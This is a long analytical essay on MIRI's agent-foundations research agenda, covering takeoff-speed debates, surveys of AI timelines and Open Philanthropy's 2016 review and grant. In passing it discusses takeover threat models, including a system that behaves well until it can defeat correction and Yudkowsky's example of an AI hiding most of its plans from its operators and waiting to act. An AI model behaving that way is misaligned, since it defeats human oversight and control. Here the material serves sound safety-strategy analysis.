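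These examples are all successes, though, so they do not show how often such attempts succeed. Soares did not count the foundational programmes that failed or that engineers ignored, and the 2014 agenda conceded that application had come before theory in many cases. Chess was also an unusually favourable subject for Shannon because its rules already defined legal moves and wins, while MIRI's researchers were still trying to define their equivalent of a win.

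The analogy also suggests that theory can take decades to become useful. Soares counted 46 years from Shannon's paper to Deep Blue, the IBM program that first won a game against world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and won a match against him in 1997. With the same lag, even a complete theory of agent foundations in 2015 would not have produced a practical system until 2061, and MIRI was nowhere near having one.

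A reasonable answer is that much of the delay in chess came from waiting for better hardware and engineering, which AI companies would supply for their own purposes. Programmers were also using search trees long before any program could beat a world champion. MIRI only needed to have the concepts ready when developers were ready to use them. But a safe design would still have to compete with ordinary methods, and companies had little reason to spend years making it competitive.

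As another precedent, Soares noted that the founders of DeepMind, the AI company, had cited Shane Legg's doctoral thesis as one of four signs that it was time to start work on human-level AI. The thesis had helped to show how a machine could in principle solve any problem of learning from rewards. Soares took the founders' use of it as evidence that theory prepares the way for practice, but the example could also be read against him, because theory may encourage people to build the thing that the theorists are worried about. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that their results could make it easier to design intelligent systems in general, but expected them to help far more with safe ones.

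### Why start early, and why MIRI?

The agenda argued that work should start at once, since it would be foolish to need a mature theory later and find that the field had not advanced. Soares and Fallenstein blamed reluctance to start on a fear of wasted effort, which they considered a bias. They admitted that the work might prove irrelevant, but said that this was true of any work done in advance.

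An early start matters less often than this suggests. Suppose the theory takes 30 years, so that work begun in 2014 finishes in 2044 and work begun in 2024 finishes in 2054. Starting earlier makes the difference only if human-level AI arrives between those two dates, because both efforts would be too late before 2044 and both would be in time after 2054. An unfinished theory may still help, which weakens this objection. But partial results would have to be very useful for the agenda to be worth as much if AI is ten years away as if it is a hundred years away.

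The case for starting early is stronger if adding people later cannot make up for lost time. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser believed something like this. In MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), they worried that faster economic growth might do harm, because extra researchers and money speed up work on AI capabilities more easily than work on safety. They were much less sure of this argument than of their main views on AI. The argument also does not fit well with the 2015 essay, in which Soares told donors that the approach could scale up dramatically because MIRI had only three researchers and a very large number of open problems. If many people could work on those problems at once, a later and larger effort could recover some of the lost years.

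The participants in 2013 disagreed about the claim that nobody else would do the work. Karnofsky thought that academics were capable of it and mainly lacked the habit of choosing problems by their importance. He and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, thought it relatively easy to rally people behind safety. But Yudkowsky saw almost no attempts at the work, and expected that MIRI would have to solve 50 or 80 per cent of a problem before it could pass the rest on to anyone else.

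Takeoff speed affects this claim too. As Shlegeris later noted in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022), in a slow takeoff alignment problems show up in weaker systems and companies start working on them. That undermines the idea that nobody else would work on safety at all, but not the narrower idea that nobody else would work on logical uncertainty, because a company with a misbehaving product has a strong reason to fix it and hardly any reason to develop a theory of ideal reasoning. The narrower idea is a reason for MIRI to do this mathematics only if the mathematics is worth doing.

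### How far did the case need a fast takeoff?

Soares wrote in 2015 that MIRI made no strong claims about exactly how quickly AI systems would attain superintelligence. He expected the research to be useful however the first such systems worked. The 2014 agenda discusses an intelligence explosion, in which a machine improves itself, becomes better at improving itself, and so advances rapidly. But Soares and Fallenstein used the idea mainly to narrow down what people needed to work on. They argued that early smarter-than-human systems might do much of the remaining research, so people should concentrate on the work they could not safely leave to those systems.

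The argument works only if lessons from weaker systems are a poor guide to the strongest ones. That would be true in a fast takeoff, because there would be few intermediate systems and little time to study them. It could also be true in a slow takeoff, so the argument does not strictly depend on speed. Systems might improve gradually over twenty years and still reach a point where they could defeat any attempt to correct them, and their good behaviour until then might be misleading. Yudkowsky's worry about context change applies to that case almost unchanged.

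A defender of MIRI can therefore give up the fast takeoff and keep much of the case against relying on tests, but loses the easy reply to Karnofsky. In a fast takeoff, researchers can't test systems, repair failures and develop theory from what they see, and that may be reason enough to work on agent foundations. In a slow takeoff they can, so agent foundations has to be better than that approach, or at least add something to it.

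In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (2022), Rice and Manheim reviewed the published and informal debate, consulted people on both sides, and found four different arguments for HRAD that people often conflated.

The most modest argument is incidental utility, which holds that HRAD improves understanding of some topics relevant to safety. Wei Dai, an independent writer on the subject, argued for instance that decision theory helps people foresee failures caused by flawed decision procedures. He did not claim that it should take priority over other work. He also warned that such research could do harm by advancing AI capabilities, and he had stopped doing it for that reason. Incidental utility applies even if takeoff is slow, but it justifies only a modest investment.

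MIRI's own staff mostly argued from the need for deconfusion. They thought researchers were too confused about basic matters such as agency and counterfactual reasoning to make AI safe, and had to become less confused first, whether or not this led to an exact theory. Yudkowsky compared the situation to planning a flight to the Moon without calculus or Newtonian physics. Confusion about minds is still a serious handicap in a slow takeoff, but researchers can also reduce it by studying the AI systems they already have. Critics such as the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that work on machine learning brings its own kind of deconfusion. In a slow takeoff, the argument is therefore still a reason to have some theorists, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that there is no hope without this particular research.

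Precise specification is the more ambitious idea that theorists can find an account of rationality exact enough for people to build an advanced AI from the ground up and understand how it reasons. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, suspected that good reasoning is inherently messy, while Dewey doubted that even an exact theory would be usable in practical systems. A slow takeoff would make developers less likely to adopt such a theory, because they would already have spent years and a great deal of money on methods that worked and would have to be persuaded to start again. Adoption is more likely if a small project with a new design can suddenly overtake everyone else.

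The last argument, prediction, is that a theory of rationality could let people predict roughly how any agent will behave, even one built by methods its engineers do not understand. Rice and Manheim explain that precise specification needs a theory that lets people understand and predict at least one advanced AI system, while prediction needs a theory that lets them do so for every such system.

Prediction is thus the hardest of the four to achieve, but it suits a slow takeoff because nobody has to abandon their existing methods, and theorists can check their predictions against a series of increasingly capable systems before much depends on them. Yet Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made this argument. Some critics had attributed it to HRAD's supporters, but its main advocate was John Wentworth, a safety researcher outside MIRI.

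Rice and Manheim also wrote that HRAD would be promising if AI safety matters, work on the safety of machine learning is unlikely to succeed, and at least one of the arguments from deconfusion, precise specification or prediction is right. Takeoff speed affects the second condition, though it isn't a condition itself, because research on existing systems is much less likely to succeed if the dangerous ones arrive suddenly and behave differently. Someone who expected a fast takeoff in 2013 therefore had a good reason to doubt the main alternative to agent foundations, but still needed a separate reason to think agent foundations would work.

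## What could reasonably be believed then about takeoff and timelines?

When MIRI chose its agenda, nobody had observed a takeoff or could run an experiment to find out how one would go, so people who argued about it reasoned from economic growth, human evolution and the history of inventions. For timelines, they at least had surveys, most of them poor, and a discouraging record of past forecasts.

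### The argument about takeoff speed

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog whether one AI project could improve itself so quickly that it overtook everyone else. MIRI published their posts as much of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that improves a set of tools, uses the better tools to improve them further, and keeps the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. The closest real project he found was Douglas Engelbart's. Engelbart proposed using computers to make better computer tools in 1962, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext to a thousand computer professionals. The team was years ahead of everyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools depend on thousands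 of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason to expect a small team of AI minds to do better.

Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list of factors that determine how far a winner can pull ahead, such as how easily rivals can copy its work and how much depends on a few crucial design choices. He added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought differences in these factors explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's tools may have helped his researchers, but they didn't change the researchers' brains, whereas an AI could improve the system that makes the improvements. This is a good objection to Hanson's argument from history, because farming, industry and Engelbart's laboratory all lacked that feature. But it leaves Yudkowsky with very little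 history to support his own view, apart from the evolution of human intelligence.

When the book came out, a post on the economics site Econlib (2013) agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places at once. The writer also doubted that superintelligence was plausible, partly on the grounds that observation is a better guide to the world than imagination. That was a fair complaint about the evidence, but it also applied to confident predictions of a slow takeoff.

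Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to state the disagreement more exactly by asking how much more mental effort an AI can put into its next improvement after using its effort to improve itself. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows exponentially. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes, which left plenty of time to shut it down. The level grew that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were delayed. With the same k and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

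Yudkowsky described three possible futures for AI in these terms. If k is below 1, self-improvement fizzles because each gain is harder to find than the last. If k is slightly above 1, growth speeds up gradually as machines take over more of the world's mental work. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the world economy would come to double in somewhere between a month and a year. If k is well above 1 and the delays are short, one system improves itself explosively before anyone can react.

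His main evidence for the explosive case was human evolution. As far as anyone could tell, natural selection had not taken ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence did not seem to become exponentially harder to find. People had also never been able to use science to make their own brains bigger or faster, so their history of steady growth might be weak evidence about machines that could.

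The best objection is that returns on mental effort may diminish steeply. In many problems in computer science, a linear gain in performance takes an exponential increase in computing power. Suppose an AI does 1,000 units of work on itself and gains only the base-10 logarithm of that, which is 3. If it puts the gain back into the work, the next result is log(1,003), or about 3.0013, and further rounds add almost nothing. Yudkowsky included this argument in his own paper, admitted that his summary of human evolution was greatly oversimplified, and called the size of the returns an open problem. The paper could lead a reader to take a fast takeoff seriously, but it was not a good reason to be nearly certain of one.

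The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked much the same question in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He treated the speed of improvement as the effort going into a system divided by its "recalcitrance", meaning how hard the system is to improve:

rate of improvement = effort / recalcitrance.

Once an AI does most of the work of improving itself, effort rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows linearly. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might well be low around the human level, since a system that had just learned to read properly could absorb whole libraries, and one limited by its hardware could often move to more of it. He considered a slow takeoff unlikely. But nobody had measured recalcitrance anywhere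 near the human level, so a critic could accept the equation and put in figures that give a slow takeoff. Hanson's objection also still applied, because one project's effort might be tiny compared with that of the rest of the world.

According to AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, Bostrom defines a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes to days, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a slow one as lasting decades or centuries. A takeoff that lasts a year is therefore moderate by his definition, but it would still be fast for MIRI's purposes, since a year is hardly enough time to study a series of failures and develop a remedy.

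In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles over a single year. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year, while one that grows by 3 per cent a year takes more than 23 years to double. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, with AI transforming the economy before the most powerful systems arrived. He reasoned that a worse version of something is usually easier to build, so it comes first, and that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would still have very large effects. He thought most technologies had followed this pattern and that nuclear weapons were the biggest exception.

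The obvious counterexample is the chimpanzee, whose brain is much like a human's but which has almost no technology. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for technological ability, whereas engineers will make each AI system as useful as they can. When he and Yudkowsky argued about the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky replied that a forerunner can have nearly all of a later system's technology but very little of its effect. For example, an AI able to hide 95 per cent of its plans from its operators would have reason to wait, while one able to hide all of them might act. He also expected regulation to keep weaker systems from changing the economy much. If so, a dangerous AI could arrive before either of Christiano's doublings, and the test would miss the developments that matter most for safety.

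The essay came too late to inform MIRI's decisions in 2014 and 2017, but Hanson had already argued for the slow view in his posts. The literature was small on both sides. When Muehlhauser reviewed AI timelines in 2016 for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), he referred readers to Yudkowsky's paper for an overview of the takeoff arguments and to a piece by Katja Grace of AI Impacts for an example of the slow view. Even people who had thought about the question for years did not settle firmly on one side. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the 2021 argument.

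### Forecasts of human-level AI

Opinions about timelines varied even more widely. In a 2009 conversation, Yudkowsky thought it fairly obvious that people would build a self-improving AI within one to ten decades, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought a few thousand years more reasonable. Muehlhauser began with this exchange when he reviewed the evidence on timelines for MIRI in May 2013, a month after it turned to mathematics.

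People become good at forecasting when they make many similar predictions and soon learn whether they were right, and nobody predicting the first human-level AI had that chance. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, by Armstrong and Sotala, examined 95 dated predictions and found that the experts contradicted one another. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later edited version of that collection, the median date by which people thought AI more likely than not was 2037. Predictions from before and after 2000 put AI about equally far in the future, which suggests that many forecasters were picking a comfortable number of years ahead rather than estimating a date.

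Muehlhauser also reviewed earlier surveys, most of which had mainly reached enthusiasts. He thought a poll of 67 computer scientists that Donald Michie reported in 1973 was more representative. Its most common answer was more than 50 years. In 2013 that answer looked likely to be right, but it was consistent with both Yudkowsky's view and Aaronson's.

Extending a trend sometimes works better than asking experts. At the 1989 computer chess championship, 43 participants guessed when a program would beat the human world champion. One named the correct year, 1997, while 28 expected it to happen later and one said never. People who extended the trend in chess ratings got almost exactly the right date. But Muehlhauser knew of no similar measure for AI in general. He also listed events that could speed up or slow down progress, such as a breakthrough in neuroscience or the end of the steady fall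 in the price of computing.

He concluded that nobody should be 70 per cent confident that AI would arrive within 30 years, or 70 per cent confident that it would take more than 100. Anyone more certain was "pretending to know too much". These limits exclude Aaronson's view but few others. They allow the chance of AI arriving by 2043 to be either 5 or 65 per cent, and the case for decades of theoretical work differs greatly between the two.

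The two large surveys of the period narrowed the range a little. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups between November 2012 and May 2013: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of two conferences on general AI, members of a Greek association of AI researchers, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They asked each person by what year it was 10, 50 and 90 per cent likely to exist, assuming that science continued without serious disruption. They also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of its arrival, and within thirty years.

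In 2016, Grace and colleagues sent a survey to every researcher who had presented a paper at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. They published the results in 2017 as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Their definition was stricter because it required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| | All respondents, 2012–13 | Most-cited AI authors, 2013 | Machine-learning researchers, 2016 |
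|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 170 of 549 (31%) | 29 of 100 (29%) | 352 of 1,634 (21%) |
| 10% chance of human-level AI by | 2022 | 2024 | About 2025 |
| 50% chance by | 2040 | 2050 | About 2061 |
| Chance of far superhuman AI within two years after that | 10% | 5% | 10% |

The figures in the first two columns are median answers. The dates in the last column come from a combined forecast of a 10 per cent chance within 9 years and a 50 per cent chance within 45 years.

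The first column probably leans towards enthusiasts. About two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted, and the largest group consisted of researchers committed to building general AI. The most-cited authors are a better sample of the field, but there were only 29 of them. Grace and colleagues had the best sample and also found the clearest sign that such answers are sensitive to small changes in wording. When they asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task, the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance within 122 years, which was 77 years longer than the forecast for tasks.

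These answers gave some support to the long timelines that agent foundations needed, but much less to a fast takeoff. In 2012–13, respondents gave a median probability of 75 per cent to far superhuman AI within thirty years of human-level AI, but only 10 per cent within two. The mean for two years was higher, at 19 per cent, because a minority thought such a fast takeoff quite likely. Even among general-AI researchers, the group most optimistic about progress, the median for two years was 15 per cent. Grace and colleagues also asked about explosive improvement in technology worldwide within two years, and the median answer was 20 per cent.

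MIRI could reasonably object that most of these researchers had never studied takeoff, and that experts in current methods are not experts in what happens once machines do the research. But that objection applies equally to the researchers' timeline estimates, so a supporter of MIRI could not fairly use the surveys to show that there was time for theory while ignoring the same researchers' answers about takeoff.

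### AlphaGo and MIRI's own estimate

By spring 2017, senior staff at MIRI had decided that short timelines were more likely than they had thought. The researchers did not agree on a figure, but their combined estimate gave "medium-to-high probability" to scenarios in which nobody had built artificial general intelligence by, for example, 2035. On average, though, they thought an earlier date moderately more likely than they had a year or two before. MIRI gave no percentages, so the statement is hard to score. It is compatible with a 20 per cent chance of arrival before 2035 or a chance of nearly 50 per cent.

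Some of MIRI's evidence was social. AI research had become better funded and was attracting more talent, leading groups such as DeepMind and OpenAI openly aimed at general intelligence, and the work showed clearer signs of making money. The technical evidence included DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which within months had gone from being unable to beat even the weakest professionals in standard play to dominating the best. MIRI's researchers were impressed that DeepMind had done this without a major conceptual advance. Existing techniques had met surprisingly few obstacles in a game that people find very hard, so they lowered their estimate of how many new ideas AI would need before it rivalled people in other areas.

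AlphaGo's jump from mediocre to unbeatable in a few months also had some bearing on takeoff. It is what Yudkowsky would have expected, and it shows that a field can have little warning before machines overtake people at a task. But Hanson could accept all of this without changing his mind, because human engineers made the improvements with methods that other laboratories also had, and mastering Go gave DeepMind no power to take over anything else.

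### Why an early arrival meant deep learning

If human-level AI arrived soon, its builders would probably use methods that already existed, because new ones take years to develop. By 2017 the leading method was deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data. MIRI's staff wrote that shorter timelines concentrated their probability on scenarios in which general AI shares features with the machine learning of the time.

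This was bad news for agent foundations. Engineers who train a neural network do not write its decision procedure or choose how it handles logical uncertainty, so a theory of how to do those things well gives them little to apply. If advanced AI arrived early, the theory would be unfinished, and if it was also built with deep learning, even the finished parts might not apply.

Suppose someone gives AI a 20 per cent chance of arriving before 2035. They think it has a 90 per cent chance of being built by deep learning if it arrives by then, and a 50 per cent chance if it arrives later. The overall probability of deep learning is

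0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58.

If they raise the chance of an early arrival to 40 per cent and change nothing else, the overall probability becomes 0.66. But a success like AlphaGo is also a reason to expect deep learning to remain the leading method for longer. If they also raise the figure for a later arrival from 50 to 65 per cent, the overall probability becomes 0.75. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how one piece of evidence could weaken the case for agent foundations in two ways.

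In 2014 people could already have reasoned that an early AI would use existing methods, but it was much less clear which ones. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI and let them choose several. About 48 per cent chose cognitive science, 40 per cent artificial neural networks, and 33 per cent methods that nobody yet knew. Logic-based systems got 21 per cent, as did algorithmic complexity theory, which is close to the work of Solomonoff that MIRI's agenda built on. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave. It was therefore reasonable in 2014 to guess that deep learning would be one ingredient among several, though by 2017 that guess needed more justification.

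MIRI still had two answers. First, long timelines leave time for new methods as well as for theory, so a group could reasonably aim its work at the futures where it was most likely to matter, if those futures were likely enough. Second, researchers could influence which methods developers used. In its December fundraiser, MIRI (2017) wrote that leading developers would need to steer deliberately towards designs that are easy to understand and align, because most others could not be made safe afterwards without delays of several years. Short timelines make that much harder, since developers would soon have to abandon a method that was already working. MIRI responded to its new estimate partly by widening its research.

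### The takeoff question in 2026

More than a decade after *Superintelligence*, the evidence is better but does not settle the question. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines measures of AI performance into a single capabilities index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, using data to December 2025, Epoch found that the best score had risen about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before it, at roughly 15 points a year. A later Epoch estimate, with data to September 2026, put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Progress therefore sped up once and then held steady, whereas explosive self-improvement should make it keep speeding up. However, an index of test scores may not capture a system's ability to do research. In September 2026 the Brazilian magazine *Exame* reported on a paper by more than twenty researchers. Some of the paper's tentative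 extrapolations suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Even if that happens, it will still be unclear whether each improvement makes the next one easy enough to find for the process to sustain itself, which is what Yudkowsky's k was meant to express.

Some people expect a fast takeoff from a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. *Foom & Doom 1*, a 2025 essay, argues that large language models are not general intelligence and that a far more powerful and fairly simple design remains undiscovered. On this view, getting from the first weak version of that design to a superintelligence would take very little research, so takeoff could be sharp and confined to one project even if the machine never improved itself. Steady progress in language models would then be weak evidence about takeoff. Someone who rejects this view can reasonably take more comfort from the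 index. The index and the extrapolations can't be used to judge what anyone believed in 2014, because they did not exist then and the question is still open.

### What a careful person could have believed

Drawing straight lines between the experts' 10 and 50 per cent dates puts the chance of an arrival by 2035 at roughly 39 per cent for all the respondents of 2012–13, 27 per cent for the most-cited authors, and 21 per cent for the machine-learning researchers of 2016. Someone in 2014 who allowed for the enthusiasts in the first group and the poor record of such forecasts could reasonably have put the chance anywhere from about 15 to 40 per cent. By 2017, AlphaGo and the growth of the field were reasons to raise that estimate somewhat, though the 2016 survey suggested keeping the increase small.

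The range of reasonable probabilities for a fast takeoff was wider. A person who relied mainly on surveys would have said about 10 per cent. That is probably a little low for the purpose, because the surveys asked about a takeoff within two years, and one that took three or four might also be too quick to learn from. Someone who had read the whole debate and found Yudkowsky's argument from evolution more convincing than Hanson's from economic history could have said perhaps 60 per cent. A much higher estimate would have meant disregarding both a capable critic and Yudkowsky's own admission that the central quantity was unknown. Almost nothing happened between 2014 and 2017 that should have changed a careful person's estimate much.

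| Belief | Reasonable range in 2014 | Reasonable range in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI arrives before 2035 | 15–40% | 20–50% |
| Takeoff is fast, if human-level AI arrives | 10–60% | 10–60% |
| Deep learning is the main method behind the first human-level AI | 25–60% | 45–80% |

The ranges are judgements, and another reader of the same evidence might move any of the limits by ten points. The last row has the weakest evidence, because respondents in 2012–13 chose approaches that might contribute rather than naming a single winner. That row also changed the most in three years.

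## What did outside reviewers conclude at the time, and why did funders still pay?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy's technical advisors strongly agreed that MIRI's research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The ranges suggested above for 2017, combined with the same illustrative 90 per cent chance that an early AI would use deep learning, give that scenario a probability of roughly 18 to 45 per cent. The advisors' firmest objection therefore applied to a scenario that was less likely than not, and they agreed less about their other objections.

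### The 2016 review

MIRI's work did not fit neatly into any academic field, and few people had the background to assess it, so Open Philanthropy's staff set up an unusually thorough review. MIRI sent them five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. All five were HRAD work, four on logical uncertainty and one on how a system can reason about systems like itself. At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection leaned towards work by newer staff, because a larger grant would pay for more people like them. This also avoided older papers that Paul Christiano, one of the advisors, might have helped write.

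Four advisors, Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and the machine-learning researcher Christopher Olah, reviewed the four written papers, with two of them reading each paper. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth result, logical induction, was a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, assessed it, after a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make AI safer. The staff and advisors then met for a day to compare their impressions.

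The reviewers concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential compared with other research. The advisors generally did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial, though some thought solutions would be useful but hard to reach. The reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisors thought a supervised student would have done substantially more.

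The main exception was a 2015 paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which tackled a version of the Löbian obstacle. They built software in which a program can check proofs about its successor, which can check proofs about its own successor, and so on for any chosen number of generations, though each extra generation requires a stronger mathematical assumption. The outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer called the work an important milestone but pointed out that Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried the method on a real program that updates itself.

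MIRI's best-received paper did little to persuade the two advisors who read it that the agenda was relevant. Both doubted that practical AI systems would ever face the problem the paper addressed, because they expected such systems to rely on rules of thumb or probabilities, as people do, rather than reason mainly by proving theorems. One still thought the work about as promising as other safety research they had seen, while the other thought it less promising than usual. Both admitted that they were not well qualified to judge its technical quality.

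The weak papers matter only for judging MIRI's decision to continue in 2016 and 2017. The doubts about relevance also apply to its earlier decisions, because they came largely from a general view of how AI systems work, and Steinhardt and Amodei had already discussed MIRI's strategy with its leaders in 2013.

### How much weight does the review deserve?

MIRI predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed. Nick Beckstead, who led the grant investigation, had asked for forecasts. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) includes the ones Soares sent him.

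| Paper | Soares's chance that an outside reviewer would rate it "good" | How the reviews turned out |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities that respect logical relations between claims | 20% | Neither outside reviewer was excited by the result, though one liked the general area |
| Probabilities that respect statistical patterns | 8% | One outside reviewer found gaps in the proofs, and the other thought it added very little |
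| Approximate answers to hard computations (unfinished) | 25% | Very mixed |
| Programs that check proofs about their successors | 10% | The reviewer was impressed |

Soares correctly predicted that most of the papers would get a cool reception, but he gave the most successful one only a 10 per cent chance. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the second result incorrect. One reviewer said the proofs did not establish it but could probably be repaired. Soares conceded the proof was a bit lax, and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications.

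If good work was likely to get lukewarm reviews anyway, such reviews reveal little about whether the work was good. Soares gave the first paper an 80 per cent chance of a rating below "good". Suppose a donor thinks it equally likely that the paper is real progress or not, and that a paper with no real progress in it would get such a rating 95 per cent of the time. After one such review, the donor's probability that it is real progress falls only to

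0.8 / (0.8 + 0.95) ≈ 0.46.

But the same reasoning makes it harder for MIRI to persuade anyone. In comments also written before the reviews, Yudkowsky predicted that the techniques people could eventually use in a safe AI would have very simple cores, and that reviewers would think they could have come up with them themselves. He saw difficult proofs as a sign that MIRI was still struggling with a confusing subject. That may be how good theory develops, but it means that reviewers would not be impressed by a simple result and should not take a difficult one as a sign of progress. A donor would therefore need other evidence that the research was going well. Soares hoped that MIRI's record of solving or failing to solve problems would eventually provide that evidence.

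The reviewers were lukewarm partly because of how the papers were meant to be read. The first two describe separate abilities that a good reasoner should have. It should notice that two contradictory claims cannot both be true, and after seeing enough digits of π it should think a distant digit as likely to be 5 as 3. Soares did not find either algorithm very interesting alone. He cared that an algorithm designed in the obvious way to have one ability could not have the other, because trying to reconcile them had led MIRI to logical induction. In a later online discussion he said that the proof in the second paper had taken less than a week. To show technical skill, he would have chosen different papers, including one on how agents can predict one another, which he had given at least a 40 per cent chance of a "good" rating. MIRI had submitted that paper too, but Open Philanthropy left it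 out because it did not meet other criteria for the review.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, explaining why he had donated to MIRI, found the comparison with a graduate student unfair. He said that if he had told a bright student to work on AI safety and come back in one to three years, he would have been ecstatic to receive what MIRI had produced. He cared whether MIRI was building a useful theory, and he thought the reviewers had mainly assessed how hard its theorems were to prove. One reviewer replied with passages in which they had questioned whether MIRI's definitions captured the original problem at all. Cotton-Barratt then accepted that the review had been at least significantly concerned with theory-building, but he still preferred to give MIRI the benefit of the doubt where the value of its work was unclear.

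Gregory Lewis, a critic of MIRI within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, was less forgiving. Because Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, Lewis struggled to imagine people who would judge it more fairly. He thought that if MIRI could not convince Dewey after 100 hours, weak research was a better explanation than misunderstanding. Soares took much of the blame for the misunderstandings. Early on, Dewey had asked which specific failure in an advanced AI each piece of research would prevent, and Soares had tried to answer, although MIRI did not choose its problems that way. When Dewey wrote down what he had understood, Soares found many places where they had misunderstood each other.

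Both explanations could be partly true. Poor communication could explain why the reviewers did not see the point of a result, but not why people who understood the argument still expected AI to develop in a different direction. Soares did not attribute that disagreement to confusion. He agreed with the advisors about how likely people were, by default, to understand the reasoning of the first smarter-than-human systems, but disagreed with them on two questions that a review of five papers could not settle. He thought that such systems would be much harder to make safe without that understanding, and that basic research could more easily change which kind of AI people built first.

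One advisor thought safety research should look more like the work that fixed a flaw in Q-learning, a popular way to train a system through rewards. Q-learning tends to overestimate how good situations are, and researchers had developed a variant that corrects the error and also improved the performance of modern systems. Soares agreed that this kind of work was a good place to focus effort, but he expected machine-learning researchers to do it anyway, so MIRI would add less by joining them.

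### Why Open Philanthropy still gave $500,000

Open Philanthropy declined to give MIRI the $1.5 million a year that would have let it expand as fast as it could. Besides its reservations about the research, Open Philanthropy worried that MIRI had very little experience with machine learning, and that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the whole problem.

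Open Philanthropy had several reasons to give MIRI some money. MIRI had worked on AI risk for years when few others did, and the reviewers might have misjudged it. Christiano had thought about these subjects longer than the other advisors and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. If the research was better than it looked, a grant could do a great deal of good, because MIRI was unlikely to get the money from conventional funders. Open Philanthropy also expected a grant to bring more people into the field without drawing many away from places where they would do more good, such as leading AI laboratories. It valued having some researchers who were unusually pessimistic about standard approaches and would look for ways those approaches could go wrong.

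Other reasons for the grant had little to do with the agenda's prospects. The advisors and staff generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for its early work explaining the alignment problem, which it had written about in depth as early as 2001. MIRI had also helped other researchers and organisations get started, and its senior staff had spent a great deal of time on the review. Open Philanthropy thought it could make a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000 partly to signal its attitude, and the sum was close to what it expected to give fairly strong academic researchers in the field.

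This was a reasonable way to treat a programme that might be underrated, and it came with something like a stopping condition. Open Philanthropy expected to renew the grant after a year but to reassess MIRI more thoroughly after two. To keep funding MIRI after that, it would probably need a stronger case that the research was relevant, impressive results from the newer machine-learning agenda, or some other new benefit. The last condition left plenty of room for judgement.

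### Dewey's estimates and Soares's reply

In 2017 Dewey published a fuller account of his own views. He said that MIRI's staff and his own colleagues disputed parts of it, and that some of it was very likely mistaken. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, that some design mistakes could be catastrophic, and that people might be unable to intervene once certain systems became capable enough. But he doubted that HRAD would provide the understanding needed to prevent such mistakes.

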